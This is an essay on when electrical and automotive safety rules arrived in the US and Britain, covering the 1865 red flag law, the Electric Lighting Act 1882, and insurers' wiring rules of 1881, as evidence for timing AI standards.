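# When Electrical and Automotive Safety Rules Arrived, and What Their Timing Implies for AI Standards

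## How to date a safety rule against the spread of a technology

Safety rules for a new technology can arrive at any point between its first sale and its adoption by nearly every household. In the United States, electrical rules came near the start of that range and federal rules for vehicle design came near the end. The National Electrical Code, a set of wiring rules backed by fire insurers, came out in 1897, when perhaps 2% of homes had electricity. Congress didn't bring vehicle design under federal safety rules until 1966, when the country had nearly one vehicle for every two people.

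Critics of early regulation often claim that standards tend to fail when they are written before people have settled into stable ways of using a technology. This claim has returned in the debate over artificial intelligence. The critics reason that anyone who writes a rule early has to guess how people will use the technology, and a wrong guess produces a rule against a danger that never comes or a rule that requires a soon-obsolete device. An equally plausible worry is that by the time uses have settled, millions of units will be in place, replacing them will be expensive, and people will already have been hurt.

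Testing the claim requires a date for each rule, a measure of how far the technology had spread by then, and a way to decide whether the rule failed.

### Standards, codes, certification and law

A *standard* is a written technical requirement, such as the largest current that a wire of a given thickness may carry. It binds nobody until a law, an insurer or a buyer demands it. Of these demands, courts enforce only the law, but an insurer can be just as persuasive by refusing to cover a badly wired shop. A *code* is a collection of standards for installation or conduct, in a form that governments can adopt as law. *Certification*, which the electrical trade calls listing, is an independent laboratory's statement that a product has passed the laboratory's tests and may carry its mark.

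The same safety rule can have several dates. A committee publishes it in one year, insurers start to require it in another, and cities make it law over the following decades. The publication year is the right one for asking what the writers could have known, but the year enforcement began matters more for asking whether the rule changed anything.

Standards also differ in what they require. A *design standard* prescribes a particular device, material or construction, such as brass terminals. A *performance standard* prescribes a test result and leaves the design to the maker, who may use any metal as long as the terminal stays below a stated temperature at full load. The difference matters for timing because an early design standard commits everyone to what its writers knew that year. An early performance standard should stay useful for longer, but it needs a test that reflects the real danger,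 and nobody may have one yet for a young technology.

A rule has failed if the authorities repeal it, if people widely evade it, if it freezes a worse design in place, or if it does not reduce the hazard. Complaints alone do not make a rule a failure. Repeal is the easiest failure to observe, but regular revisions to a code do not count as repeal, because the code stays in force. A frozen design is a case of *lock-in*, the persistence of a design or rule because changing it has become too costly. It is hardest to show that people obeyed a rule to no effect, because that requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. For example, fires per wired home might fall after a new rule only because manufacturers had started to make better wire.

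Late rules can fail in all the ways on this list, and they are also handicapped by the *installed base*, the equipment already in use when a rule takes effect. Rules often exempt that equipment, so a late rule may take decades to cover most of the equipment in use. Counting only failed rules also makes waiting look better than it is, because the count omits deaths from the years when there was no rule.

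### Two American series

An *adoption curve* plots the share of households or people using a technology each year. A safety rule is *early* if it appears before a tenth of households have the technology, and *late* if it appears after *mass adoption*, the point at which half of households have it. Both cut-offs are conventions, and a rule that appears between them is neither early nor late.

The usual figures for the share of American homes with electricity are 8% in 1907, 16% in 1912, 34.7% in 1920, 68% in 1930 and 78.7% in 1940. They circulate widely, often without a source. *The System Builders*, a set of teaching slides, gives the first three with no reference. Shmoop's *The 1920s Statistics*, a study guide, gives 35% for 1920 and 68% for 1929 (the share had nearly stopped rising by then, so 68% serves for both 1929 and 1930). The chart in Our World in Data's *Share of United States households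 using specific technologies* (2017) combines data from more than a dozen publications. The household series comes from page 827 of *Historical Statistics of the United States, Colonial Times to 1970*, a Census Bureau compendium. The Bureau cites that page in *US Census Bureau Daily Feature for October 21* (2016) when it states that more than one house in five had no power in 1940.

Some points on the curve are more reliable than others. The 1940 figure is a count from that year's census, the first to ask about home lighting, which found electric lights in 78.7% of occupied homes according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. Earlier figures rest on other evidence. A government chart, *Penetration Rates of Consumer Technologies*, uses staff estimates for 1908–11, 1913–16 and 1918–20, according to its source note, so a smooth line through those years depends a good deal on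 those estimates.

The spread of cars is better documented because owners had to register them. The Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900* (1997) gives a total for every year from 1900 to 1995, mostly from state authorities, though according to a footnote there are "numerous estimates". Cain's *Motor vehicle registrations, by vehicle type* prints the same totals, rounded, for the later online edition of *Historical Statistics*, so it doesn't independently confirm them. The last column below shows the totals divided by the population, in round figures.

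| Year | Registered vehicles | US population | Vehicles per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 8,000 | 76 million | 0.1 |
| 1910 | 468,500 | 92 million | 5 |
| 1920 | 9,239,161 | 106 million | 87 |
| 1929 | 26,704,825 | 122 million | 219 |
| 1966 | 93,949,852 | 197 million | 477 |

These totals include trucks and buses, which made up about 1.1 million of the 9.2 million vehicles in 1920. They also count vehicles, whereas the cut-offs for early and late rules are shares of households. A rough conversion gives about one automobile for every ten households in 1915 (2.3 million automobiles and some 22 or 23 million households) and about one for every two by 1923 (13.3 million automobiles and some 26 million households). Some households owned two cars, and some cars were taxis or belonged to businesses, so household ownership reached one in ten and one in two somewhat later than those years.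 By this estimate, a traffic law of 1910 is safely early and a vehicle standard of 1935 is almost certainly late, but a rule from 1924 would be hard to classify.

### A worked example with the household figures

Adoption curves often look like a stretched S: slow at first, then steep, then flat as the technology runs out of new users. The usual mathematical model is logistic growth, which *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) describes with two parameters, a growth rate *r* and a ceiling *K*. The number of users *N* changes at the rate

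dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K).

While *N* is small the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As *N* approaches *K* the bracket shrinks toward zero and growth stops. An S is awkward to fit by eye, but plotting N/(K − N) on a logarithmic axis turns it into a straight line. For households the natural ceiling is 100%, so with *p* as the share that has electricity and *t* as the year, the line is

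ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + bt.

The odds, p/(1 − p), are the number of homes with electricity for each home without it. Two observations fix the line, and all the other values follow from it. If *t* is the number of years since 1907, the 8% figure for that year gives a = ln(0.08/0.92) = −2.442, and the 68% figure for 1930 gives ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.754. The slope is the difference divided by 23 years, b = (0.754 + 2.442)/23 = 0.139, so the odds grew by about 15% a year.

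| Year | Recorded share | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1897 | no count | 2.1% |
| 1907 | 8% | 8% (used for the fit) |
| 1912 | 16% | 14.8% |
| 1920 | 34.7% | 34.6% |
| 1930 | 68% | 68% (used for the fit) |
| 1940 | 78.7% | 89.5% |

The curve fits very well between its two fixed points. It crosses 10% in about 1909 and 50% in about 1924, so a wiring rule counts as early up to 1908 or so and as late from the mid-1920s. The match for 1920 is a little lucky. Dating the 68% figure to 1929 instead of 1930 raises the curve's 1920 value to 36.5%, which is still close.

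Extending the trend line back to 1897, the year of the National Electrical Code, gives a share of about 2%. No records from before 1907 can confirm this estimate, and it could easily be wrong by half. But the share was 8% in 1907 and had been rising, so it must have been lower in 1897. The code is therefore an early rule, whatever the exact share was that year.

Extended forward, the curve overshoots the 1940 census by almost eleven percentage points. More data in the middle would not have revealed this error in advance. Suppose a forecaster in 1920 had drawn the line through the 1907 and 1920 figures alone. It would have predicted 68% for 1930, which was exactly right, and the forecaster would then have had good reason to trust its prediction of just under 90% for 1940.

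The share of homes with electricity slipped to 67% by 1932 because of the Depression. *Dynamic Model of Markets of Homogenous Non-Durable* (2011) fits American electrification with the Bass model, a relative of the logistic curve in which people adopt partly by imitating earlier adopters, and finds the expected S-shaped curve. But the fit leaves out the departures from average growth in the 1920s boom and the slump that followed, which a forecaster would have needed to know about.

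The other was that the homes still without electricity were not like the homes that already had it. *Commonalities*, a comparison of rural electrification with rural internet access, recounts that city households gained electricity in large numbers after 1910, while suppliers passed over the countryside because lines to scattered customers cost too much. By 1932 well over 80% of urban homes had electricity, but only 11% of farm homes did. Farms made up roughly a fifth of American homes, so connecting every non-farm home would have brought the national share to little more than 80%. Fitting a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% assumes that the last fifth of households would get electricity in the same way as the rest. Many of them got it because Congress passed the Rural Electrification Act of 1936, which provided loans for rural lines and could not have been predicted from earlier adoption.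 The farm share reached 35% by 1941.

Estimating a technology's spread in a year between two recorded figures is fairly safe, but projecting past the last figure is risky even when the curve's fit to the earlier data has been excellent. That risk is harmless when dating old rules but matters much more for a technology that is still spreading, where nobody yet knows which of today's rules will turn out to have been early.

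### What household curves leave out

A household series begins when people bring a technology home, which is usually after it is in use elsewhere. Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station, the first commercial central power station in the United States, opened in 1882 with 59 customers in and around New York's financial district. The 1900 census counted 50,717 electricians, when about 3% of homes had electricity, according to the logistic curve. Most of them were not working in houses. In 1912, the first year for which the U.S. Census Bureau's *Use of Electric Energy* breaks down consumption by type of user, homes used 910 million of the country's 25,000 million kilowatt-hours, less than 4%. Industry used 11,250 million and commercial customers 4,076 million.

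People faced the hazards of electricity in factories, theatres and city streets well before the average home was wired, so whether a rule counts as early depends on whose exposure is measured. The 1897 wiring rules were early relative to household adoption, but the people who wrote them could learn from fifteen years of central-station power in commercial buildings. If those rules turned out well, that may be weak evidence about rules written before anyone has experience with a technology. Car ownership also understates exposure, because a pedestrian in a busy city in 1915 faced the danger every day without owning a car.

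The larger difficulty is that the claim being tested is about use, and adoption is only a proxy for it. A *use pattern* is what people do with a technology, where they do it, and with what other equipment. It is *stable* once it has stopped changing in ways that create new kinds of hazard. A rising share of households does not show whether use is stable. In 1912, when a sixth of homes were connected, the electric companies' trade association published a book of appliances for every room of the house. Fortnightly's *Electric Appliances for the 1912 Home* picks out several of them, including a corn popper, a foot warmer, a stable groomer and a sweating blanket. Nobody could have said then which of these a wiring rule should provide for.

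People can keep changing how they use a technology after its adoption curve flattens. Between 1930 and 1932, the share of homes with electricity fell by one percentage point, while the electricity that homes used rose by 8%. Over the whole decade, home consumption more than doubled, from 11,018 to 24,068 million kilowatt-hours. Growth in the number of connected homes explains well under half of the increase, and the rest came from households using more electricity. Some of that was surely the same lamps burning longer, which creates no new kind of hazard, and some was refrigerators and heaters on circuits that electricians had laid for lighting. Consumption figures don't distinguish between the two, so one has to look at what people plugged in, what caught fire, and how the rules changed in response.

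## British laws that came before the motor car and public electricity supply, 1861–1896

The Locomotive Act 1865, a national law, governed powered road vehicles in Britain twenty years before Carl Benz built his first working motor car in Germany. The Electric Lighting Act 1882, also national, governed public electricity supply when only a handful of British towns had any. Critics blame the 1865 Act for the loss of Britain's car industry and the 1882 Act for delaying electrification by most of a decade.

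### A law for traction engines

Parliament wrote the 1865 Act for the traction engine, a heavy steam tractor that hauled loads along roads, ploughed fields and powered other machinery. Manufacturers had been building such engines since about 1850. The Act's full title, as given in the Canal & River Trust's *An Act for further regulating the use of Locomotives*, refers to the use of locomotives on roads "for agricultural and other purposes".

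The UK Parliament's *Locomotive Act 1861* dealt mostly with damage to roads. It required wider tyres on heavier engines, limited engines to seven feet in width and twelve tons in weight, and required at least two people to drive them. The 1865 Act raised the crew to three and limited speed to 4 miles per hour in the country and 2 in towns. One of the three had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, warn riders, signal the driver to stop when necessary and help horses past the engine. Safety may not have been the only motive, since horse-drawn carriage operators and the railways had lobbied hard for the law, according to The Independent (2015).

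In 1878, seven years before Benz's first car, Parliament dropped the flag requirement for England. Under the new rule, the walker had to stay at least 20 yards ahead but did not have to carry anything. The speed limits and the crew of three stayed. Motor Sport's *Red Flag* (2014) corrects the common belief that the London to Brighton run of November 1896 celebrated the flag's abolition.

Motorists could still be prosecuted under the rest of the law. In January 1896 William Arnold drove an imported Benz, the first car seen in Kent, past a constable's cottage at about 8 miles per hour. The constable chased him, presumably by bicycle, and stopped him half an hour later. Arnold had one passenger and nobody walking in front of the car. He paid over £4, most of it in legal costs.

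Seven months later, the UK Parliament's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* created a class of "light locomotives" that were exempt from the older restrictions. These vehicles had to weigh under three tons unladen, tow no more than one other vehicle and give off no visible smoke or vapour in normal running. They needed a bell or similar device, and a lamp at night. They could travel at up to 14 miles per hour, or any lower limit that the Local Government Board, a government department, set. The Board could also regulate how they were built, so later changes would not always need a new Act.

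### Whether the law cost Britain a car industry

For the first twenty of the thirty-one years between 1865 and 1896, no country had a working petrol car, so Britain had no car industry to lose. These dates fit poorly with the popular claim, now repeated in arguments about AI rules, that the 1865 Act "effectively stopped innovation in powered road transport" for over a quarter of a century. The Independent quotes those words from an unnamed writer.

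The story is more plausible for the last eleven years, when French and German makers took the lead while British law held a light car to walking pace. The English inventor Edward Butler showed plans for a petrol tricycle in London in 1884, a year before Benz's car ran, and built the machine in 1888. On a public road, the law would have required a crew of three, one of them on foot. This could easily have put off investors.

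Still, starting late is much less serious than losing an industry, and Britain went on to build cars in large numbers after 1896. The United States had no national red flag law, yet it had only 8,000 registered vehicles in 1900. However, the Acts would have discouraged anyone who hoped to revive the steam carriages that ran regular passenger services in England in the 1830s, averaging about 12 miles per hour over longer distances. Those services had stopped long before 1861, so the Acts did not end them, and nobody can say what a revival with better engines would have achieved.

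Parliament's broad definition of a locomotive harmed motorists. The 1861 Act applied to anything "propelled by Steam or any other than Animal Power", and the 1865 Act, extracts of which are reprinted in Mental Floss' *Ridiculous U.K. Traffic Laws of Yore*, used the same phrase. This put every future engine under rules meant for traction engines. The speed limits survived for traction engines. In 1916, Commercial Motor's *The Law of Locomotives* still advised owners to keep to 4 miles per hour on the open road and 2 in towns. By then, "locomotive" roughly meant a vehicle that weighed more than five tons or drew more than one trailer.

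The drafters of the 1865 Act could have exempted the motor car without foreseeing it, so their mistake was not just a result of legislating early. The 1861 Act already sorted engines by weight to set tyre widths, and its lightest class was engines of up to three tons. Parliament used almost the same limit in 1896 to free the motor car. If the 1865 Act had applied the flag and the walking pace only to engines above three tons, it would have covered the heavy machines that worried people and left light ones alone, whatever powered them.

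Timing did affect how long the mistake lasted. Parliament took eleven years after Benz's first car to correct the definition, probably in part because the law kept cars off the roads and so limited the number of motorists who might have complained.

### The purchase clause of the Electric Lighting Act

The Electric Lighting Act 1882 was an economic law, though it also let the Board of Trade, the department responsible for commerce, make public safety regulations. Those regulations caused little of the later argument. In *The State and Electrical Distribution* (1891), F. W. Beauchamp Gordon attacked nearly everything else about the Act but thought the Board's rules were stringent "and very properly so".

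The government mainly wanted to prevent monopoly. Gas and water companies had grown powerful under earlier Acts, and ministers did not want electricity suppliers to do the same. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Lord Sudeley, who introduced the bill in the House of Lords, conceded that electric power was "still in its experimental stage", but he wanted a general law that would also cover its future development.

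A company could get an order from the Board of Trade to supply a district, which allowed it to dig up the streets for its cables. Section 27, the controversial part, let the local authority force the company to sell after 21 years. The price was the market value of the land, buildings and plant at that date, with nothing added for goodwill or profits. If the authority did not buy, it got another chance every seven years. Parliament took the model from the *Tramways Act 1870*, which gave local authorities the same right over tramways after 21 years.

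Gordon, who worked in the electricity business, explained why terms that suited a tramway could ruin an electricity supplier. A tram company had its route to itself and could expect passengers as soon as the cars ran, but an electricity company had to persuade people to pay for wiring before it could sell them anything, and gas was cheaper. If the company expected to receive only the value of its used machinery when it was sold after 21 years, it had to recover the rest of its capital from customers by then, which pushed the price of electricity up further. It would also have little reason to buy better equipment in the last few years before the sale.

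Before the Act passed, Lord Salisbury, then leader of the opposition in the Lords, objected that the companies would bear all the risks while the public took all the profits. The Lord Chancellor answered that the companies had accepted the terms and that one was ready to make 95 applications.

Parliament lengthened the proposed term twice. The bill of April 1882 set it at seven years, a Commons committee raised it to 15, and the Lords raised it to 21. When the bill returned to the Commons in August, Joseph Chamberlain, the President of the Board of Trade, said he had changed his mind within a few months, according to Hansard. He had expected companies to try out electric light in a street or a few houses, but they were now planning installations costing hundreds of thousands of pounds. Lewis Dillwyn, the member for Swansea, opposed a long term because the technology was so new. He thought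 that even 15 years of monopoly would "crystallize the invention" by protecting whatever the first companies installed.

By Gordon's account, the Board of Trade granted 55 orders to companies under the Act in 1883, but only one remained in force by 1886, for Birmingham, where the holder had built nothing. Parliament amended the Act in 1888, doubling the term to 42 years and requiring valuers to consider that the works were ready for immediate use. New orders also needed the local authority's consent unless the Board waived it. Gordon complained that the Board never waived consent in the 1890 session, which gave a veto to many towns that owned the competing gasworks.

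### Why electrification stalled

Britain did fall behind the United States in electric lighting and power supply. Shiman, in *Explaining the Collapse of the British Electrical Supply Industry in the 1880s* (1993), reports 235,000 arc lights in use in the United States in 1890, against 700 on British streets. (An arc light is a very bright lamp in which current jumps a gap between two carbon rods.) The United States had almost 2,000 central power stations in 1891, while Britain had 25 in 1889, by one count.

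The older explanation, which businessmen offered at the time and many historians have repeated, is that the 1882 Act stunted the industry. Gordon argues forcefully for this view but is hardly neutral, since he published his essay in a collection subtitled *An Argument Against Socialism and Socialistic Legislation*. The main rival explanation is cheap gas. Shiman puts the price of British gas in the early 1880s at under 90 cents per thousand cubic feet, compared with $2 or more in many large American cities. But he adds that the cheap coal and labour that kept British gas prices low should have made electricity cheaper too.

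Kennedy and Delargy (2025), in *The False Start*, put most of the blame on a share collapse. In 1882 British investors paid £2.2 million in cash for shares in 39 electrical ventures. Edison raised about £370,000 in total before 1886. Almost half of the British money went to Anglo-American Brush, which held the rights to an American arc-lighting system, and to the regional companies that bought licences from it. In August 1882 the directors of Anglo-American Brush paid out the licence money as a special dividend and as bonuses for themselves. In December they demanded more cash from shareholders to repay undisclosed bank loans. By early 1884, shares on which investors had paid £8 were worth £1. By the end of 1885 all but one of the licensed companies had gone into liquidation, and their shareholders had recovered less than a tenth of their money.

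Parliament passed the Lighting Act in the same month as the special dividend, so a simple comparison of the years before and after 1882 cannot separate their effects. In *Shorting the Future*, Kennedy and Delargy (2020) used share prices and found that regulation had an "imperceptible impact" on the industry's stock market launch that year. Their later study adds evidence that a determined company could avoid the Act altogether. Local authorities had power over suppliers because they controlled the streets. In Liverpool, the engineers Arthur Holmes and John Clough Vaudrey strung their cables over roofs instead and began supplying hotels, theatres and homes without asking anyone's permission. Suppliers on the south coast also worked without authorisation.

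Gordon also knew about such companies. He listed three central stations operating in 1886, all with overhead wires and no legal powers, and took them as proof that nobody could work under the Act. Both readings have some force, since the Liverpool company survived but stayed small until the law changed. It had only £20,000 of share capital at the end of 1887. In 1888 it obtained permission to lay cables under the streets, and by 1896 its share capital was about £269,000.

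Kennedy and Delargy traced 17 private suppliers that local authorities eventually bought, only one of them through a compulsory sale. They calculated an average annual return to shareholders of 11.1%, weighted by the amount invested. They say in the text that this average covers the 14 companies that were not in liquidation when sold, but the 11.1% in their table includes all 17, with three at zero. On these figures, municipal purchase was far from the confiscation that investors had feared.

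The average is weaker evidence about the 1882 terms than it seems, because 12 of the 17 companies date from after the 1888 amendment and the founding date of another is uncertain. The four that were certainly in business earlier returned 2.7% (Brighton), 4.3% (Hastings), 9.3% (Liverpool) and 12.4% (Eastbourne). These are also the companies that lasted long enough to attract a buyer. An investor in 1883 could not have known how generous the towns would be, and fear of the purchase clause could have stopped a project whether or not the fear was justified.

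The money raised by new supply companies suggests that it did. The figures below, from the same study, cover suppliers founded after 1882.

| Year | Raised by new supply companies |
|---|---|
| 1883 | £50,000 |
| 1884 | £1,000 |
| 1885 | £15,000 |
| 1886 | £60,000 |
| 1887 | £561,000 |
| 1888 | £434,000 |

It is hard to attribute a ninefold jump in one year to fading memories of the crash, although they presumably were fading by 1887. Kennedy and Delargy link the wave of new companies to the expected change in the law. They accept that the Act held back investment, and call it "premature". They object most to its assumption that cautious local authorities should control electricity supply, which they consider more harmful than the 21-year limit. Local control tended to confine suppliers within town boundaries just as alternating current was making it cheaper to serve a wide area from one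 station. They also point out that the Act applied to the whole country, whereas American and German towns could try different arrangements and copy the ones that worked.

The word "premature" is only partly right. Chamberlain's change of mind supports it, because the business was growing faster than Parliament could write terms for it. But Salisbury had identified the main defect of the purchase clause before the Act passed, without needing more experience of electricity. The clause came from the rules for tramways, just as the rules for cars came from those for traction engines. In both cases Parliament applied terms designed for an older technology to a newer one with different needs.

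### Wiring rules from the engineers

In the same summer, engineers wrote rules about the physical danger of electricity. On 11 May 1882, the Council of the Society of Telegraph Engineers and of Electricians, a professional body, appointed a committee to consider the risk of fire from electric lighting. Its members included R. E. Crompton, who installed lighting systems, and the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin. The Society's *Rules and Regulations for the prevention of Fire Risks* is dated 21 June, less than six weeks later.

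The Society's engineers seem to have written these rules on their own initiative, not at insurers' request. A newspaper report from the autumn of 1882, Papers Past's *The Electric Light and the Insurance Companies*, describes the rules as guidance for insurance companies. But the document mentions only the Society's own Council, and it is addressed to people with electric lighting on their premises. *A brief history of the IEE Wiring Regulations*, from the Society's present-day successor, the IET, mentions several accidents beforehand and no outside request. Some insurers already had rules of their own by then. New York's fire insurers had adopted theirs in 1881, and the Phoenix Fire Office, a British insurer, had published wiring rules in February 1882.

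Many of the 21 rules (the IET counts 19) rest on simple physics. A wire that is too thin for its current gets hot, so the committee limited conductors to 150°F and let the installer choose the thickness. This was an early performance standard. Circuits had to have fuses, pieces of metal that melt and cut off the current when it rises too high, and the committee called these "of the very essence of safety". Other rules prohibited using gas or water pipes as part of the circuit and required hard casing wherever rats or mice might gnaw the wires. Bare wires over houses had to clear the roof by at least seven feet, a rule that came shortly before suppliers began using the rooftops to avoid the Lighting Act.

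Some of the committee's numerical limits did not last. It allowed no more than 200 volts between any two points in a room, and British homes now receive a nominal 230. Changing that limit in a law would have required an Act of Parliament, whereas the engineers only had to publish a new edition of their rules. They published one in 1883, and their successors have continued since. The rules are now British Standard 7671, which reached its eighteenth edition in 2018.

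These rules are a better test of early standard-setting than the American code of 1897, because the British committee had almost no experience of central stations, while the American code's writers had fifteen years of it. The committee's members did know a great deal about telegraph wires and arc lamps. Their rules have clearly not been repealed and did not stop wiring practice from changing, but it is much harder to say whether they prevented fires.

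For a long time many people in the trade ignored the Society's wiring rules. Insurers and consulting engineers preferred their own versions, and by 1899 at least 26 sets were in circulation. A contractor wiring a house might have to satisfy one set from the electricity supplier and another from the owner's insurer. The Society, by then renamed the Institution of Electrical Engineers, tried to win over the insurers before its 1897 edition but had little success. By 1916, thirty-four years after the committee first met, more than 50 insurers had adopted the Institution's rules.

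## Fire insurers' wiring rules before most homes had electricity, 1881–1897

The New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of the city's fire insurers, adopted rules for electric wiring on 19 October 1881. Edison's Pearl Street station began supplying electricity to the public ten and a half months later, on 4 September 1882.

Electric light was in use by 1881, mostly in buildings with their own generators. By October 1882 the Edison Electric Light Co listed 123 of these private plants in the United States, with about 22,000 lamps. Other firms sold arc lamps for streets, mills and large shops.

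Insurers learned about the danger from accidents. In May 1881 the New York Post's *Fire from Electric Wires* described one that had alarmed them. Edison's company blamed arc lighting, and complained in a January 1882 bulletin that arc-light fires had "somewhat prejudiced insurance people" against its own incandescent lamps. In an August 1881 letter to Sherburne Blake Eaton, Charles Batchelor told the company about a visit from officials and scientists shortly after a fire. He showed them the wiring, and they admired the "perfect safety of the system". Then he held a covered wire in a flame to show that the insulation would not burn. The test did not rule out that an overloaded wire could ignite the wood beside it.

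Many insurers knew too little about electric lighting to argue. In November 1881, Edward Payne wrote to Thomas Edison that he was about to lecture California's underwriters on the hazard of electric lighting and knew nothing about the subject. Edison noted on the back of the letter that Payne could have any information he needed.

The best-known figure from the early years comes from the Associated Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies, which found electrical fires in 23 of the 65 New England mills it insured, as *125 and Counting* (Earley 2021) reports. The group covered some $700 million of property by 1896, far too much for 65 mills, so the 65 were probably the mills with electric light. Earley gives no date or original document for the count. If the count is right, more than a third of these mills had an electrical fire, which would explain why insurers did not wait for more evidence.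 It doesn't show that electricity was worse than what it replaced. The Edison company made this point in December 1882 by publishing its own totals for gas of 78 deaths and 2,571 fires, though far more buildings had gas than electricity.

### The rules of 1881

The rules fit on one page. The New York Board of Fire Underwriters' *Text of 1881 "Code"* has five numbered items, while the reprint in Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC* (1999) divides nearly the same text into seven.

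The first rule dealt with heat by requiring wires to have 50% more conductivity than the lamps were calculated to need. A current *I* heats a wire of resistance *R* at the rate I²R. A wire with 1.5 times the conductivity has two thirds of the resistance, so the same lamps heat it a third less. The margin also left limited room for an owner to add lamps later. At √1.5 times the planned current, or about 1.22 times, the thicker wire produces as much heat as the thinner one would have at the planned load. A shop wired for 100 lamps could therefore have about 122 before using up the margin. The insurers named no maximum temperature, so the rule's protection depended on the electrician's calculations being correct.

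Wires also needed thorough insulation and a double coat of "some approved material". If two bare wires touch, the current bypasses the lamps and rises sharply, which can make the wires spark or melt.

Insulation in 1881 was poor, and the insurers also required space around the wires. Installers had to fasten wires at least 2½ inches apart for incandescent lamps and 8 inches apart for arc lamps, and keep all of them 8 inches from other wires and from metal. Arc lamps needed the wider gap because they ran at higher voltages. They were usually wired in series, and each lamp added about 50 volts, so a loop of 40 needed about 2,000 volts. Edison's incandescent lamps were wired in parallel and ran at about 110 volts. Wires had to be easy for the insurers' surveyors to inspect. Where wires passed through a floor or partition, the Board's inspector had to approve how the installer kept them off metal.

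Arc lamps were themselves a fire hazard, because their carbon rods burned in the open and could drop glowing fragments. The insurers banned open lamps and required a glass globe with a closed bottom. In mills, shop windows and other places with flammable goods, the globe also needed a chimney with a spark arrester. The insurers also required insulation on the metal frames of chandeliers, which could otherwise carry current from a damaged wire.

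The last rule covered buildings that took electricity from elsewhere. They needed a shut-off where the supply came in, and the occupier had to turn the supply off when the lights were not in use. This left less time for a fault to start a fire, and the shut-off also let someone cut the current once a fire had begun. The rule was sensible for central-station supply, and the insurers had it ready before Pearl Street opened. But turning off the whole supply with the lights is practical only if a building uses electricity for nothing else, so here the insurers did write an early pattern of use into a rule.

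The rules also left out fuses. The British engineers called fuses essential the following June, and Edison's company was already discussing wire gauges for its fuses, which it called "safety catch plugs", in February 1882. The 50% margin gave some protection against a modest overload but almost none against a short circuit.

### How insurers enforced rules without a law

Applicants for the New York Board's permission to use electric lights had to state the number and kind of lamps and where the electricity would come from, and include a "known electrician's" estimate of how much electricity was needed. They also had to submit at least three feet of the wire, and the electrician had to certify how much current it could carry.

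Edison's letters from 1883 give some idea of how the insurers' wiring rules worked in practice. On 23 May he asked the New York Board of Fire Underwriters for a copy of the form it issued when it passed an electric company's wiring, and for a letter endorsing his fire precautions. Two days later, in a letter to William A. Anderson, he accepted that one of the Board's rules made this impossible but said the rule should be dropped. In August he told the Board that he was having the work it had requested done at his Goerck Street premises and would then arrange an inspection.

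The Board's power came from the way fire insurance was sold. After fires in Chicago in 1871 and Boston in 1872 bankrupted about a hundred insurers, local boards of insurance agents began to fix prices. By the mid-1880s such boards operated in cities throughout the country, according to Baranoff's history of American fire insurance. They inspected buildings, and some raised the price for defects such as missing fire doors and lowered it for improvements. They could also charge more for bad wiring. An owner could not easily find a less strict insurer, because 20 or more companies might each insure $1,000 or $2,000 of a single commercial building, and they had little reason to undercut one another.

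In 1888, insurers were allowing well-installed electric lighting at no extra charge, according to Musgrave Heaphy, who was largely responsible for the rules of Britain's Phoenix Fire Office. In a letter reprinted by Papers Past, he called such a system "one of the most secure of all methods of lighting", but said that bad workmanship made a building "extremely hazardous".

The threat to withdraw insurance had no force against owners who had none, and by Baranoff's figures, roughly 40% of the property that burned in the United States in 1890 was uninsured. The system also depended on a price cartel. Ohio outlawed collusion among insurers in 1885, and 18 more states had followed by 1906, though insurers usually got around these laws by setting up bureaus that published "advisory" prices.

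Evasion was another problem. William Brophy, who worked with Boston's wire department, said in 1896 that legitimate contractors gave him no trouble, but that other men did cheap work without telling the insurers or the city inspector and then tried to hide it. By then, some governments had passed laws to support the rules that insurers had started. Massachusetts required every city to appoint an inspector of wires, and Pittsburgh enforced wiring rules through city ordinances.

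Nobody seems to have kept figures showing how many fires the rules prevented. Even the cause of a single fire could be in dispute. In a June 1883 letter to Charles Edward Chinnock, Edison passed on a suggestion from the underwriters' secretary that the company's men go to every fire in the Pearl Street district to protect or disconnect the wires and to "see that no blame is attached to us".

### Deaths from overhead wires

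Fire insurers lost money when buildings burned, but not when a fallen wire killed a pedestrian, so cities had to deal with that danger themselves. Fall River, Massachusetts, banned overhead electric light wires as early as February 1882, according to another Edison bulletin. New York State passed a law in 1884 requiring wires to be put underground in its largest cities, but the companies mostly left them up.

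On 11 October 1889 John Feeks, a telegraph lineman, touched a live wire while working above a busy street in Manhattan. Edison wrote in *The Dangers of Electric Lighting* (1889) that several thousand people saw him die. Fallen wires had already killed passers-by in New York and other cities. Three days after Feeks died, the mayor brought a resolution on the wires to the city's Board of Electrical Control. The lighting companies obtained an injunction, but a court lifted it in December, and city crews began cutting down poles and wires.

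Edison thought burying high-voltage wires was a mistake. In a passage excerpted in Tesla Universe's *Newspaper and magazine articles related to Nikola Tesla*, he argued that they would be more dangerous underground, because they would be closer to people and moisture could connect two wires as effectively as direct contact. His competitors depended on high voltages, so he stood to gain from this argument. His own low-voltage system had used underground conductors from the start, as the biography *Thomas Alva Edison* recounts.

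Experience in Boston went against him. By 1896 the city had underground circuits fed by dynamos of up to 7,000 volts, and Brophy knew of only one burnout, which he put down to carelessness. He remembered that a few years earlier nobody could cover insulated wire with lead satisfactorily, and that this had held up the burying of high-voltage lines. Once there was a demand for lead-covered cable, manufacturers learned to make it. (Underground wiring was not free of faults. At the same meeting William Merrill, an insurance engineer, remarked that burnouts on Edison's own underground system were common enough for insurers to notice.)

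New York's response was much less orderly than the insurers' rules. Its 1884 law set a drastic requirement early but had little effect for five years, until a public death made further delay politically impossible. The insurers required less, but they could inspect each building before it was connected and withhold insurance if the owner refused to comply.

### Rival codes and the conference of 1896

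The New York rules spread quickly among insurers. The National Board of Fire Underwriters adopted them in 1882, and Boston's insurers issued similar ones a month later. But each body could amend its own version, and the electric companies wanted to influence the rules too.

In 1890 the National Electric Light Association, the electric companies' trade body, brought together 14 insurance organisations and several manufacturers at Cape May, New Jersey. They agreed on the outline of a common code and set up a joint bureau to maintain it. A committee finished the code the following year, and insurers generally accepted it, but the bureau never met again. In 1893 insurance inspectors formed the Underwriters' National Electric Association and issued their own national rules. In 1896 Brophy, speaking for the electric companies, complained that the insurers had excluded the companies from every revision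 since Cape May.

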